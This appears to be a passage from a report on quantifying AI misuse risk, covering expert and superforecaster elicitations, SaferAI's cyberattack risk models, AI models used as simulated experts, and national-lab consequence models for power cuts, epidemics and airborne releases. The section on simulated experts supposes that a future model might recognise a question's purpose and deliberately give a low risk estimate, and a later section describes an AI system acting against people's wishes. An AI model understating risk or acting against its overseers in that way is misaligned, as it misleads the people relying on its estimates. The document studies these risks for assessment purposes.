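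Taken literally, the specialists' answers then implied a yearly risk of 1.5 percent. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists a few months later for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median for 2028 was again 0.3 percent. The panel was different, and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which if anything should have raised the estimate. People may be bad at predicting how evidence will change their minds.

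Participants in the second survey also predicted the results of the Active Site laboratory trial, so their forecasts could be checked. The median virologist expected 30 percent of novices to complete the central tasks without AI and 40 percent with it, while the median superforecaster expected 8 and 16 percent. The actual figures were 6.6 percent without AI and 5.2 percent with it. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy. Still, the result is a good reason to test specialists' calibration before relying on their probabilities.

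Selecting the most accurate people didn't change the risk estimate much. The 15 participants who did best on 12 checkable questions had a median of 0.18 percent for the outbreak. The middle half of the whole panel's answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial results, 26 people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The answers also moved closer together, but participants had seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial results may not be the only reason.

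### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

Disagreement was even more systematic in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran with 169 people from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The median AI specialist gave a 12 percent chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave about 2 percent. For human extinction from AI, the figures were 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

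The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These results weaken the case for preferring superforecasters' lower risk estimates because of their track record. They don't confirm the higher estimates, since predicting AI test scores is a different task from predicting deaths.

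In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel about the same kind of catastrophe. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median specialist put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The gap between these estimates is nearly as large as the gap between the two groups in 2022. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than specialists about a smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. They put the chance at 70 percent, and specialists put it at 62 percent.

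Elicitations with different designs can be very hard to reconcile. In a Delphi study of 272 experts, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports, the panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trends. The University of Queensland (2026) explains that "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be at least

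$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\ \text{percent}$$

The specialists on the institute's panel gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller harm, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031. Multiplied by their 62 percent chance that it happens by 2050, that gives only about 15 percent by 2031. The 24 risks overlap heavily, which lowers the 85 percent, and the Delphi figures assume that nobody acts to reduce the risks. With practical measures in place, the panel put only five of the 24 above 10 percent. But people who rate many dangers one at a time may never notice the total their answers imply. An agency should show experts that total and let them revise their answers.

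### From benchmark scores to attack steps

An analyst needs a probability for each branch of an event tree, and broad forecasts don't provide these. The non-profit SaferAI has tried to get them by asking experts what a test score means for one step of an attack.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which experts considered criminals who had already tricked their way into a large company and now needed working malware. The experts were told that, without AI, the criminals succeed 25 percent of the time. They then looked at five exercises from Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each exercise, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if their AI model could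 solve that task but nothing harder.

The experts' answers rose from 30–35 percent for the models of the time to 40–65 percent for a model that could solve every task in Cybench. But only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood what was asked. The experts worked in two groups, and Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, which is more than the effect the experts attributed to the models of the time.

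For the full study in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. The study used the IDEA protocol for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert had to assess ten factors at five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates per round, each with a range and reasons. Superforecasters led the discussion between rounds.

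The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Probabilities can't exceed 100 percent, which may explain part of the difference. One expert apparently overlooked the no-AI baseline and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's average reasonably reported wide uncertainty, but others were confident.

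The link between the exercises and the attack steps was also weak in places. Krys, who co-wrote the study, acknowledges that some experts thought the exercise they saw had little to do with the step they had to estimate. An agency could instead describe a particular model in detail and ask experts about the attack step directly. That would probably give a better estimate for that model, but SaferAI's approach gives analysts a table they can reuse with the next model's scores. More realistic tests, such as cyber ranges, would improve both approaches.

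### AI models as simulated experts

SaferAI had nine scenarios but only enough expert time for one. For the rest, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and a human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, and they sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would have a smaller effect than a less capable one.

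Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked a simulated panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 on the panel, the average error was about five percentage points and the correlation with the true scores was 0.91 to 0.98. When the researchers concealed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation vanished or turned negative on two of the three benchmarks. The predictions therefore relied heavily on the models' prior information about named AI systems, which would help much less in predicting how a criminal group behaves.

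The simulated experts' uncertainty was less reliable than their best guesses. Their plausible ranges contained the truth in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Giving one model five roles also added little diversity, so such a panel is closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts. After discussion, the average difference between roles was 0.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 between different underlying models in the same role.

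Simulated experts have considerable practical advantages, such as making a badly worded question easier to correct. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's tests, the briefing stated that 30 percent of victims pay and that the amount paid is $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the amount when a victim pays. The researchers found the error in the recorded reasoning, reworded the question and ran the panel again, whereas with human experts they would have had to reconvene them.

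Jackson and colleagues think AI estimators may match or even exceed people on some forecasting tasks. However, good forecasting scores are only indirect evidence that a model can estimate the probabilities in an event tree. Forecasts about dated events can eventually be checked against what happened, but it may never be possible to check an estimate of the chance that a certain kind of attacker defeats a certain defence.

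Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, since the estimates come from the same kind of system whose danger is in question. A model may have absorbed its developers' assumptions about risk, or a future model may recognise the purpose of the question and give a low estimate. An agency can reduce the influence of developers' assumptions by using models from several developers and comparing their estimates with those of human panels. Seed questions would expose a model that is ignorant or overconfident, but not one that answers these checkable questions accurately and understates the risk on the others. Simulated experts are therefore least suitable for estimating the risk of loss of control.

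## Simulating how much damage would follow

Trials and expert panels can help an analyst estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, but the analyst also needs to know how much damage a successful attack would do. The national laboratories have simulated the effects of hurricanes, epidemics and reactor accidents for decades. Much of this work applies to AI risks, because a disconnected power line has the same effect whether a storm or an AI-assisted attacker disconnected it.

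### Failures that spread between networks

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, built a model called HEADOUT to estimate how many customers a hurricane will leave without power. Conzelmann, Folga and colleagues (2018), in *Hurricane Impact Simulation Using Argonne's HEADOUT Model*, explain that analysts usually run it three days before landfall. They take wind speeds and storm surge from the official forecast and map the wind across the region. A fragility curve then converts each wind speed into the share of customers likely to lose power. Leaving out the surge, the calculation is

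$$\text{customers without power} = \sum_i N_i\,F(v_i)$$

where $N_i$ is the number of customers in area $i$, $v_i$ is the wind speed there and $F$ is the fragility curve. If 5 percent of 200,000 customers lose power in one area and 40 percent of 50,000 in another, the total is 30,000.

For two storms that reached Hawaii in 2018, the forecast and the actual count differed by factors of 1.5 and 1.25. In earlier tests on 17 storms, the largest error was for Hurricane Irene, partly because forecasters had predicted winds of 90 miles per hour and actual winds were about 75.

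For a cyberattack, the analyst has to specify which lines and substations the attackers switch off, because there is no wind speed from which to estimate the damage. Another Argonne model, EPfast, can then recalculate how electricity flows through the remaining lines and track the further lines that fail as a result. The grid may split into islands, and the calculation continues until supply matches demand in each of them. The output is the amount of power lost and the area affected.

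Other networks then begin to fail. Water utilities need electricity for their pumps, and mobile phone masts have batteries that last only hours. Grid operators need communications to monitor and control their equipment, so a failure can spread back to the grid. A map of the connections is not enough to predict this. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) points out that failures also spread through the way the systems operate, and uses a model in which a facility can run at reduced capacity as well as fail completely. Argonne has also worked on linking its power and natural gas models, as Portante, Craig and colleagues (2016) describe in *Modeling Electric Power and Natural Gas Systems Interdependencies*.

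Los Alamos and Sandia started a joint centre for such work, the National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center, in 1999. It later became part of the Department of Homeland Security, where it serves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to CISA's *National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center (NISAC)*.

In the centre's best-known forecast, made for Hurricane Katrina in August 2005, analysts warned that a storm of Category 4 or above would probably flood New Orleans for weeks or months and cost up to $10 billion in the first week, according to Fox News' *Docs Show Government Forewarned About Katrina Damage*. The levees failed, about 80 percent of the city flooded, and engineers needed some six weeks to pump the water out. The forecast was right about the flood but too optimistic about the levees, since meteorologists later concluded that Katrina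 had weakened to Category 3 by landfall. It also came too late to be much use. The centre delivered it about six hours before the storm hit, according to a news report that the Mississippi journalist Donna Ladd passed on. By Hurricane Irene in 2011, the centre could produce an analysis in under 12 hours, and officials used it to brief emergency managers, according to the Sandia Lab News article *Sandia helping nation find best way to protect infrastructure*.

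### What the power cut would cost

Economists usually divide the cost of a disruption into direct, indirect and induced losses. Direct losses come from businesses that have to stop work, indirect losses fall on other businesses in the supply chain, and induced losses arise because workers without pay spend less. *Economic Model for Estimation of GDP Losses* (Bixler, Outkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a Sandia model that grew out of a tool for the Department of Homeland Security.

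For the electricity operator, suppose that the power cut idles 400,000 workers who each produce $500 of value a day. The direct loss is $200 million a day. Suppose also that every dollar of lost output costs other businesses in the region 40 cents, and that their losses spread in the same way. The total is then

$$\$200\ \text{million} \times (1 + 0.4 + 0.4^2 + \ldots) = \frac{\$200\ \text{million}}{1 - 0.4} \approx \$333\ \text{million a day}$$

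The remaining input is how long the power stays off, which depends on what the attackers damaged and how quickly staff can repair it. An analyst might summarise many simulation runs like this, again with illustrative numbers:

| Time until power returns | Probability if the attack succeeds | Loss | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 days | 40% | $0.5 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 6 days | 40% | $2 billion | $0.8 billion |
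| 15 days | 20% | $5 billion | $1.0 billion |

If the attack succeeds, the mean loss is therefore $2 billion, and the loss has a 60 percent chance of exceeding $1 billion. Half of the mean comes from the 15-day case, so a plan that limited the worst power cuts to six days would lower the mean to $1.4 billion, even if it prevented no attacks.

These figures leave out deaths, such as those of people who depend on medical equipment at home. They also use the same loss for the tenth day as for the first. Daily losses might instead fall as businesses rent generators, or grow as water supplies fail and people leave. Bixler and colleagues note that most models of this type leave out adaptation and recovery. Their model lets the user set a recovery period for the national economy. In tests on hypothetical accidents at five nuclear plants, its loss estimates differed from those of Sandia's older method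 by at most 16 percent. This is some evidence that the model was programmed correctly, but both methods could still be wrong about a real accident.

Modellers have little data on cyberattacks to check their models against. Sprintson and Oughton (2025), in *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods*, put the cost of American power outages at about $150 billion a year and report that natural hazards cause 87 percent of them. A good fit to past outages is therefore mostly evidence that a model works for natural hazards.

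### The spread of disease

An epidemic model needs to know how easily the disease passes between people, how long they stay infectious, how many are already immune and how they behave. The simplest version divides the population into people who can catch the disease, people who have it and people who have recovered, and calculates the flow between the groups day by day. The most important input is the basic reproduction number $R_0$, the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. If nobody changes their behaviour, the share of the population $z$ that eventually catches the disease satisfies

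$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$$

At an $R_0$ of 1.2, about 31 percent of people catch the disease, and at 1.5 about 58 percent do. A small error in $R_0$ can therefore nearly double the estimated harm from a disease that spreads slowly. For very contagious diseases, the same error hardly changes the total, but it does change how fast the disease spreads and therefore how much time there is to respond.

Los Alamos has also built far more detailed models. In 2006 its researchers and academic colleagues simulated an influenza pandemic among 281 million individual Americans, who mixed at home, work and school and travelled between cities. They could then compare how many people would be ill over time under different policies, such as vaccinating children first or closing schools.

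The COVID-19 pandemic showed how uncertain the inputs can be. In early 2020 Steven Sanche and colleagues at Los Alamos estimated an $R_0$ of 5.7 from the outbreak in Wuhan, with a range of 3.8 to 8.9. Earlier estimates had been between two and three. The estimates differed partly because the teams used different figures for how fast cases were growing and for the time between one infection and the next. If cases double every three days, each infected person infects about four others when that interval is six days and about eight when it is nine.

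Los Alamos also published regular forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. In 2022 Estee Cramer and colleagues compared 27 models that had forecast American deaths, including the laboratory's. About two thirds of the models beat a simple baseline that assumed no change. Errors were three to five times as large for forecasts 20 weeks ahead as for those one week ahead. People changed their behaviour, governments changed the rules and the virus changed. An estimate of deaths from a pathogen designed with AI would be much less certain, since nobody could measure its $R_0$ before the outbreak.

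### Material released into the air

To estimate the harm from a radioactive, chemical or biological release, modellers start with the source term, a description of what escapes, how much, when and from what height. They combine it with the weather and terrain to calculate where the material travels and settles, then convert the concentrations into doses and expected illnesses. For a steady release at ground level, a common approximation for the concentration directly downwind is

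$$C = \frac{Q}{\pi\,u\,\sigma_y\,\sigma_z}$$

where $Q$ is the amount released per second, $u$ is the wind speed, and $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_z$ measure how far the plume has spread sideways and upward. Doubling $Q$ doubles $C$, so any error in the size of the release carries over in full to the dose.

Lawrence Livermore runs the National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center, which dates from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Its main model tracks simulated particles as wind carries and turbulence scatters them. The center can produce a first automatic prediction in 5 to 15 minutes.

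In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the centre began its largest response. *Atmospheric Dispersion Modeling* (Sugiyama, Nasstrom and colleagues, 2012) reports that 32 of the centre's staff helped produce more than 300 analyses. In the first week the staff calculated that material released on 11 and 12 March would reach the American West Coast on 15 and 16 March, which agreed with later detections. They also predicted that doses nearly everywhere in the United States would stay below the levels that call for protective action, and measurements confirmed this.

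The task was harder close to the plant, because the centre knew very little about the state of the reactors. Its staff had to work backward from radiation readings to estimate the size of the release. They based one estimate on readings from Japanese ground stations and checked the results against aircraft readings they had not used. Of the model's values, 34 percent were within a factor of two of the measurements, 78 percent within a factor of five and 88 percent within a factor of ten. In another comparison, 64 percent were within a factor of two, but this was a weaker test because the team had fitted that version to an aerial survey on 18 March and checked it against a survey of largely the same fallout eight days later. Accuracy within a factor of five is good enough to decide where to send monitoring teams, but it leaves a wide range for the number of people harmed.

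Analysts use MACCS, Sandia's reactor consequence code, mainly to study hypothetical accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has spent more than $50 million on it, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *MELCOR Accident Consequence Code System* (2021). Because the weather during a future accident is unknown, the code samples from a full range of weather, as Nosek (2020) explains in *Overview of the MACCS Consequence Analysis Computer Code*. It also simulates evacuation and decontamination. The code produces a distribution of health effects and economic losses, which analysts need to estimate risk.

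*Atmospheric Transport and Consequence Analysis of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (Bixler and Clayton, 2020) used Sandia's tools and a separate air-transport program to reconstruct the accident from the reactors to the fallout. It found that the results agreed "remarkably well" with the observed pattern. But Sandia's 2016 estimate of the release had not reproduced that pattern, and the team used the fallout map to help correct later estimates. The estimated total also changed between versions, from nearly 30 petabecquerels of radioactive caesium to less than 15 and then to almost 25. The study is good evidence that the tools can reproduce a known accident, but much weaker evidence that they could have predicted it. In a deliberate release, attackers choose the source term and may also wait for suitable weather.

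### What changes when attackers and defenders use AI

After a hurricane, utilities in other states send repair crews and spare parts. If AI helped a group attack ten electricity operators at once, all ten would compete for the same crews and transformers, and the combined loss could be well above ten times $2 billion. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) describes a simulation of New York's grid in which losses also rose disproportionately. A cyberattack or a heatwave alone caused negligible economic losses, but together they left 2.4 gigawatts of demand unmet and cost the state's economy $2 million. When the researchers doubled the attacker's resources, the shortfall rose to 21.8 gigawatts and the cost to $21 million. The dollar amounts are small because they cover only lost daily output, but the roughly tenfold rise is a good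 reason not to estimate the damage from several attacks by multiplying the damage from one.

Simultaneous releases of a pathogen would mainly reduce the time health officials have to respond. If cases double every three days, an epidemic that starts with 100 infected people in different cities is about 20 days ahead of one that starts with a single person. A model that assumes the outbreak starts with one person in one place would overstate the response time by those 20 days.

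Faster attackers could also interfere with the recovery. Storm modelers can safely assume that the damage stops before repairs begin, but attackers still inside the network might disconnect lines as staff reconnect them. If this extended half of the six-day power cuts in the example to 15 days, the mean loss would rise from $2 billion to $2.6 billion. The chance of losing more than $1 billion would stay at 60 percent, so an agency that reported only that chance would miss the increase.

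Defenders' use of AI could reduce the loss. If AI tools helped staff restore power a third faster in every case, the mean loss would fall to about $1.3 billion. Exercises might show whether this is realistic, but past recoveries can't, because the crews didn't have such tools. Argonne has already written hurricane and cyberattack scenarios for grid operators' training simulators, and six full shifts at PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, trained on one of the scenarios. A laboratory could run the same scenario with and without AI on each side and compare the time to restore power.

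No consequence model exists for loss of control in general. If it took a specific form, such as an AI agent switching off the operator's substations, engineers could use their ordinary grid models. But for an AI system that keeps acting against people's wishes, they would have to know what it would damage next, how people would respond and when it would stop. Crews eventually restore power, epidemics run out of people to infect, and radioactivity decays, but analysts have no comparable basis for assuming a recovery from a permanent loss of control. They can still describe such a scenario, but using a loss figure from a pandemic or a war would make the estimate look more precise than the evidence allows.

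### The Department of Energy's 2024 assessment

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess the risks from AI every year. The Department of Energy's cybersecurity office prepared the first assessment for the energy sector with support from Livermore. *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (Department of Energy, 2024) announced a public summary in April 2024. It lists ten broad uses of AI in energy and four kinds of risk: accidental failures of AI, attacks on AI systems, hostile uses of AI, and tampering with the software supply chain. The department called the assessment interim and planned to update it by the end of the year.

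The four categories are a reasonable start on identifying what can happen. In December 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the assessments for all the infrastructure sectors and concluded in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Department of Homeland Security needed to give the agencies better guidance. None of the assessments had measured both the likelihood of a harm and its size, although Livermore and the other laboratories already had models for estimating the size of some of these harms.

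President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the requirement for yearly assessments. The department's main AI programme is now the Genesis Mission, which combines the laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI systems. It funds AI tools that help run the grid and support operators in real time (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, 2026). The department also funds research on protecting AI that detects faults in the grid (University of Arkansas, *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI*, 2026). Officials say AI is helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another (Federal News Network, *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026). Better models of those dependencies could improve the loss estimate for an attack on the electricity operator, whether or not the attackers used AI.

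## Combining the parts into one estimate with its uncertainty

To turn the loss from one power cut into a yearly risk, an analyst multiplies it by how often attacks are likely to succeed. For the electricity operator, the full calculation is

$$\text{yearly risk} = f_{\text{attempt}} \times p_{\text{entry}} \times p_{\text{spread}} \times p_{\text{disruption}} \times L$$

where $L$ is the mean loss if the attack succeeds and the other factors come from the event tree. The table compares a world in which no attacker has AI with one in which attackers use it. All the values are illustrative:

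| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Entry | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Spread | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Disruption | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| **Successes a year** | 0.002 | 0.0144 | 7.2 |
| **Expected loss a year, at $2 billion each** | $4 million | $28.8 million | 7.2 |

AI makes the risk about seven times as large, although no single factor more than doubles. A tester who studied only the entry step would find a 20 percent improvement and might conclude that AI hardly mattered.

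The expected loss is an average over many years. At 0.0144 successes a year, about 69 years in 70 would pass without a long power cut, and the other would cost around $2 billion. The table also assumes the same loss per power cut with and without AI. If AI tools helped the operator's staff restore power a third faster, the expected loss with AI would be about $19 million a year.

### The SaferAI method

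SaferAI, the non-profit that asked experts to translate benchmark scores into attack probabilities, has developed a six-step procedure for this kind of calculation, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the factors without AI, pick benchmarks that indicate how much AI would help, estimate the factors again with AI, and combine the results.

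Murray and colleagues' categories of attacker, target and method could produce 560 combinations. They kept a small set of scenarios that were realistic, mostly had precedents, and covered the ways AI seemed likely to help attackers. This selection favours familiar attacks. They think that is acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months, but it would be a poor basis for a longer one.

Each scenario has four main factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage. The 0.3 attempts a year in the electricity example might come from three groups that each try once a decade. Separating the number of attackers from the attempts each makes helps because AI could bring in new attackers, let existing ones work faster, or both.

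The analysts then split the probability of success into steps. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, but each split also commits the analysts to particular routes. An expert asked whether a foreign government could get into a network can draw on everything they know, including routes nobody has written down. An expert who has to estimate three named routes separately can't use much of that knowledge.

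The team based its estimates without AI on incident reports, historical rates and reviews by specialists. To check whether a reviewer was scrutinizing the estimates, they gave one cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, including three they had deliberately falsified and supported with made-up reasons. The expert objected to all three. This was a small test with one person, but an agency could easily repeat it.

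The analysts next turn each expert's best guess and range into a probability distribution. When the quantity is itself a probability, they use a Beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. It has two shape parameters, $a$ and $b$, and a mean of $a/(a+b)$. For example, $a = 4$ and $b = 6$ give a mean of 0.4, the value for the spread step with AI, and put 90 percent of the distribution between about 0.17 and 0.66.

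Numbers of attempts and amounts of damage have no natural upper limit, so the team uses a related distribution called PERT. If the lowest possible value is $a$, the most likely is $m$ and the highest is $b$, its mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Suppose an expert thinks the most likely number of attempts a year is 0.2, but that it could be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9. The mean is then 0.3. An analyst who multiplied the experts' most likely values would use 0.2 and understate this factor by a third.

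Finally, the analysts run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the values and records the result, then repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

For the electricity operator, suppose the entry probability is known and each of the other four factors could plausibly be half or twice its value in the table. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the yearly risk could be 16 times too high or too low. But if the errors are independent, they partly cancel. In that case, if each factor's 90 percent range runs from half to double its table value, and errors by the same ratio are equally likely in either direction, the 90 percent range for the yearly risk is a factor of about four either way, or roughly $7 million to $115 million.

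Like SaferAI's simulation, this range describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss. It does not show how much losses would vary from year to year. Analysts can show both by running one simulation inside another. The outer one draws the uncertain rates, and the inner one draws the attacks that happen in a given year. Murray and colleagues left this out to keep the first version simple. They also warn that their method probably understates the risk where a few extreme events cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

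### What the nine cyber models found

SaferAI applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The team compared the risk without AI to the risk if attackers had full use of the best AI systems of October 2025:

| Attack | Attackers | Estimated risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Amateur | Higher (largest rise) |
| Data theft with purchased passwords | One to three people | Higher |
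| Stealing logins to sell | One to three people | Higher |
| Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Professional criminal group | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small company | Professional criminal group | Higher |
| Ransomware against a large company | Professional criminal group | Lower |
| Sabotage of a regional electricity utility | Leading national hacking organisation | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large multi-state utility | Leading national hacking organisation | Higher |
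| Theft of weapons designs | Top unit of a leading state | Lower |

The regional utility closely resembles the hypothetical operator. It has about 500,000 customers. The attackers move from its office network to its control equipment and cut off service to tens of thousands of people for hours or days.

The team also estimated the risk from an AI system that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks they used, and these estimates were considerably higher. For the large utility, the simulated experts thought the AI of 2025 offered little help with sophisticated attacks, but a system able to complete the benchmark would help more. AI has advanced a good deal since October 2025, so the higher estimates are probably the better guide to what attackers can do now.

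To see which factors caused the change, Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. When the factors multiply, each factor's share is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of the total ratio. In the electricity example, attempts account for $\ln 1.5 / \ln 7.2$, or 21 percent of the increase. Entry accounts for 9 percent, and spread and disruption for 35 percent each.

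No factor was the main driver in all nine models. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver, partly because the simulated experts expected the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure to hold attackers back. Among the steps of an attack, AI seemed to help most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage, but this varied a lot between scenarios.

The two falls in estimated risk deserve suspicion. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also tended to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, and that alone lowers the mean. If the range for attempts changed from 0.1–0.9 to 0.1–0.3 while the most likely value stayed at 0.2, the mean would drop from 0.3 to 0.2 and the estimated risk would fall by a third.

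Human experts also estimated one of the scenarios, ransomware against small companies. They expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. Most of the gap came from the simulated experts' lower estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers. These differences compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If three quantities are each 70 percent too low, their product is too low by a factor of 37.

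The intervals widened in nearly all the models as the assumed AI became more capable. In the human estimates for ransomware, the mean was above the middle half of the distribution, so a small share of very bad possibilities accounted for much of the expected loss. No single factor explained most of the uncertainty, so an agency couldn't have made these estimates precise by studying only the number of attackers, for example.

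Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their models assume that attackers get past any safeguards on the AI and that defenders don't improve. The team suggests accounting for safeguards with an extra factor, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That factor should multiply only the added risk, since attackers whom the safeguards stop can still attack without AI. If half of the attempts in the electricity example had unrestricted help, the rate would be

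$$0.002 + 0.5 \times (0.0144 - 0.002) = 0.0082\ \text{successes a year}$$

Halving the whole rate would give 0.0072, which is slightly too low because even perfect safeguards would leave a rate of 0.002.

### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying average probabilities gives the wrong answer if the same thing makes several steps easier. Suppose two steps of an attack each succeed with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.7, and the two values are equally likely. The average for each step is 0.4. If the values vary independently, the chance that both steps succeed is

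$$0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$$

But if the two probabilities are always high together or low together, it is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.7}{2} = 0.25$$

which is more than half as much again. With three such steps, the figures are 0.064 and 0.172, so the assumption of independence would make the risk look almost two thirds smaller than it is. Dependence can also lower the risk. If attackers who move fast are easier to detect, one step might be at 0.7 whenever the other is at 0.1, and the chance of completing both would be only 0.07.

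Skill is an obvious reason for the steps to be correlated, and AI is another. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues note that a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. They say most current risk models still assume the steps are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

Conditional probabilities, like those in the event tree, remove part of the problem. In the example, attackers who have completed the first step are mostly the ones with a 0.7 chance, so their average chance at the second step is 0.625, not 0.4, and the average chance of completing both steps is $0.4 \times 0.625 = 0.25$. SaferAI asks its experts for conditional probabilities, but they may find these hard to judge and could easily return to thinking about the average attacker.

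SaferAI's simulation also draws all the factors in a run from the same expert. A pessimist's high estimate for one step is therefore combined with that person's high estimates for the others, and the final range reflects how much the experts disagree about the problem as a whole. If each run mixed estimates from different experts, many of their differences would cancel and the range would look too narrow.

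The method still leaves out the link between the chance of success and the number of attempts, though easier attacks should attract more attackers. Suppose it is equally likely that there are 0.1 attempts a year with a 1.6 percent success rate or 0.5 attempts a year with an 8 percent success rate. The averages are the same as in the electricity example, 0.3 attempts a year and 4.8 percent, but the expected number of successes is 0.0208 a year instead of 0.0144, or 44 percent more.

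Analysts can't estimate every such link, because five factors have ten pairs that might move together and ten factors have 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling the links can add so many uncertain numbers that it defeats its purpose. It is usually more practical to look for one or two common causes and model those.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which arrows show what influences what. Each variable, or node, has a set of possible states. A node with no incoming arrows has a probability for each state. Every other node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that influence it. Given new evidence about one node, the network recalculates the probabilities for the others.

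For the two steps above, the common cause could be a node for whether the attackers' AI model can find its way through unfamiliar networks. The analyst thinks this is as likely as not. Each step has a 0.7 chance of success if the model can do it and a 0.1 chance if it can't. Testers now try the model on a cyber range, which a model with the skill passes 90 percent of the time and a model without it passes 30 percent of the time. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives

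$$P(\text{skill} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

and the chance that both steps succeed rises from 0.25 to

$$0.75 \times 0.49 + 0.25 \times 0.01 = 0.37$$

If the model fails, the chance drops to 0.07. A single test result changes the estimates for both steps without the analyst having to ask the experts again. The analyst can also use the network to reason backward from an outcome. If a real attack completed both steps, the probability that the attackers' model had the skill would be 0.98.

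An analyst can combine expert opinion with data in a similar way, by treating an expert's judgement as if it came from a certain number of observations. For example, a Beta distribution with shape parameters 4 and 6 has the same weight as ten observed attempts, four of them successful. If testers then see six successes in ten runs on a cyber range, the parameters become 10 and 10, and the mean rises from 0.4 to 0.5. But a run on a cyber range is weaker evidence than a real attack. If the analyst counts each run as a quarter of an observation, the mean rises only to 0.44. This discount is also a judgement, and the analyst should state it because it can affect the estimate as much as the test result does.

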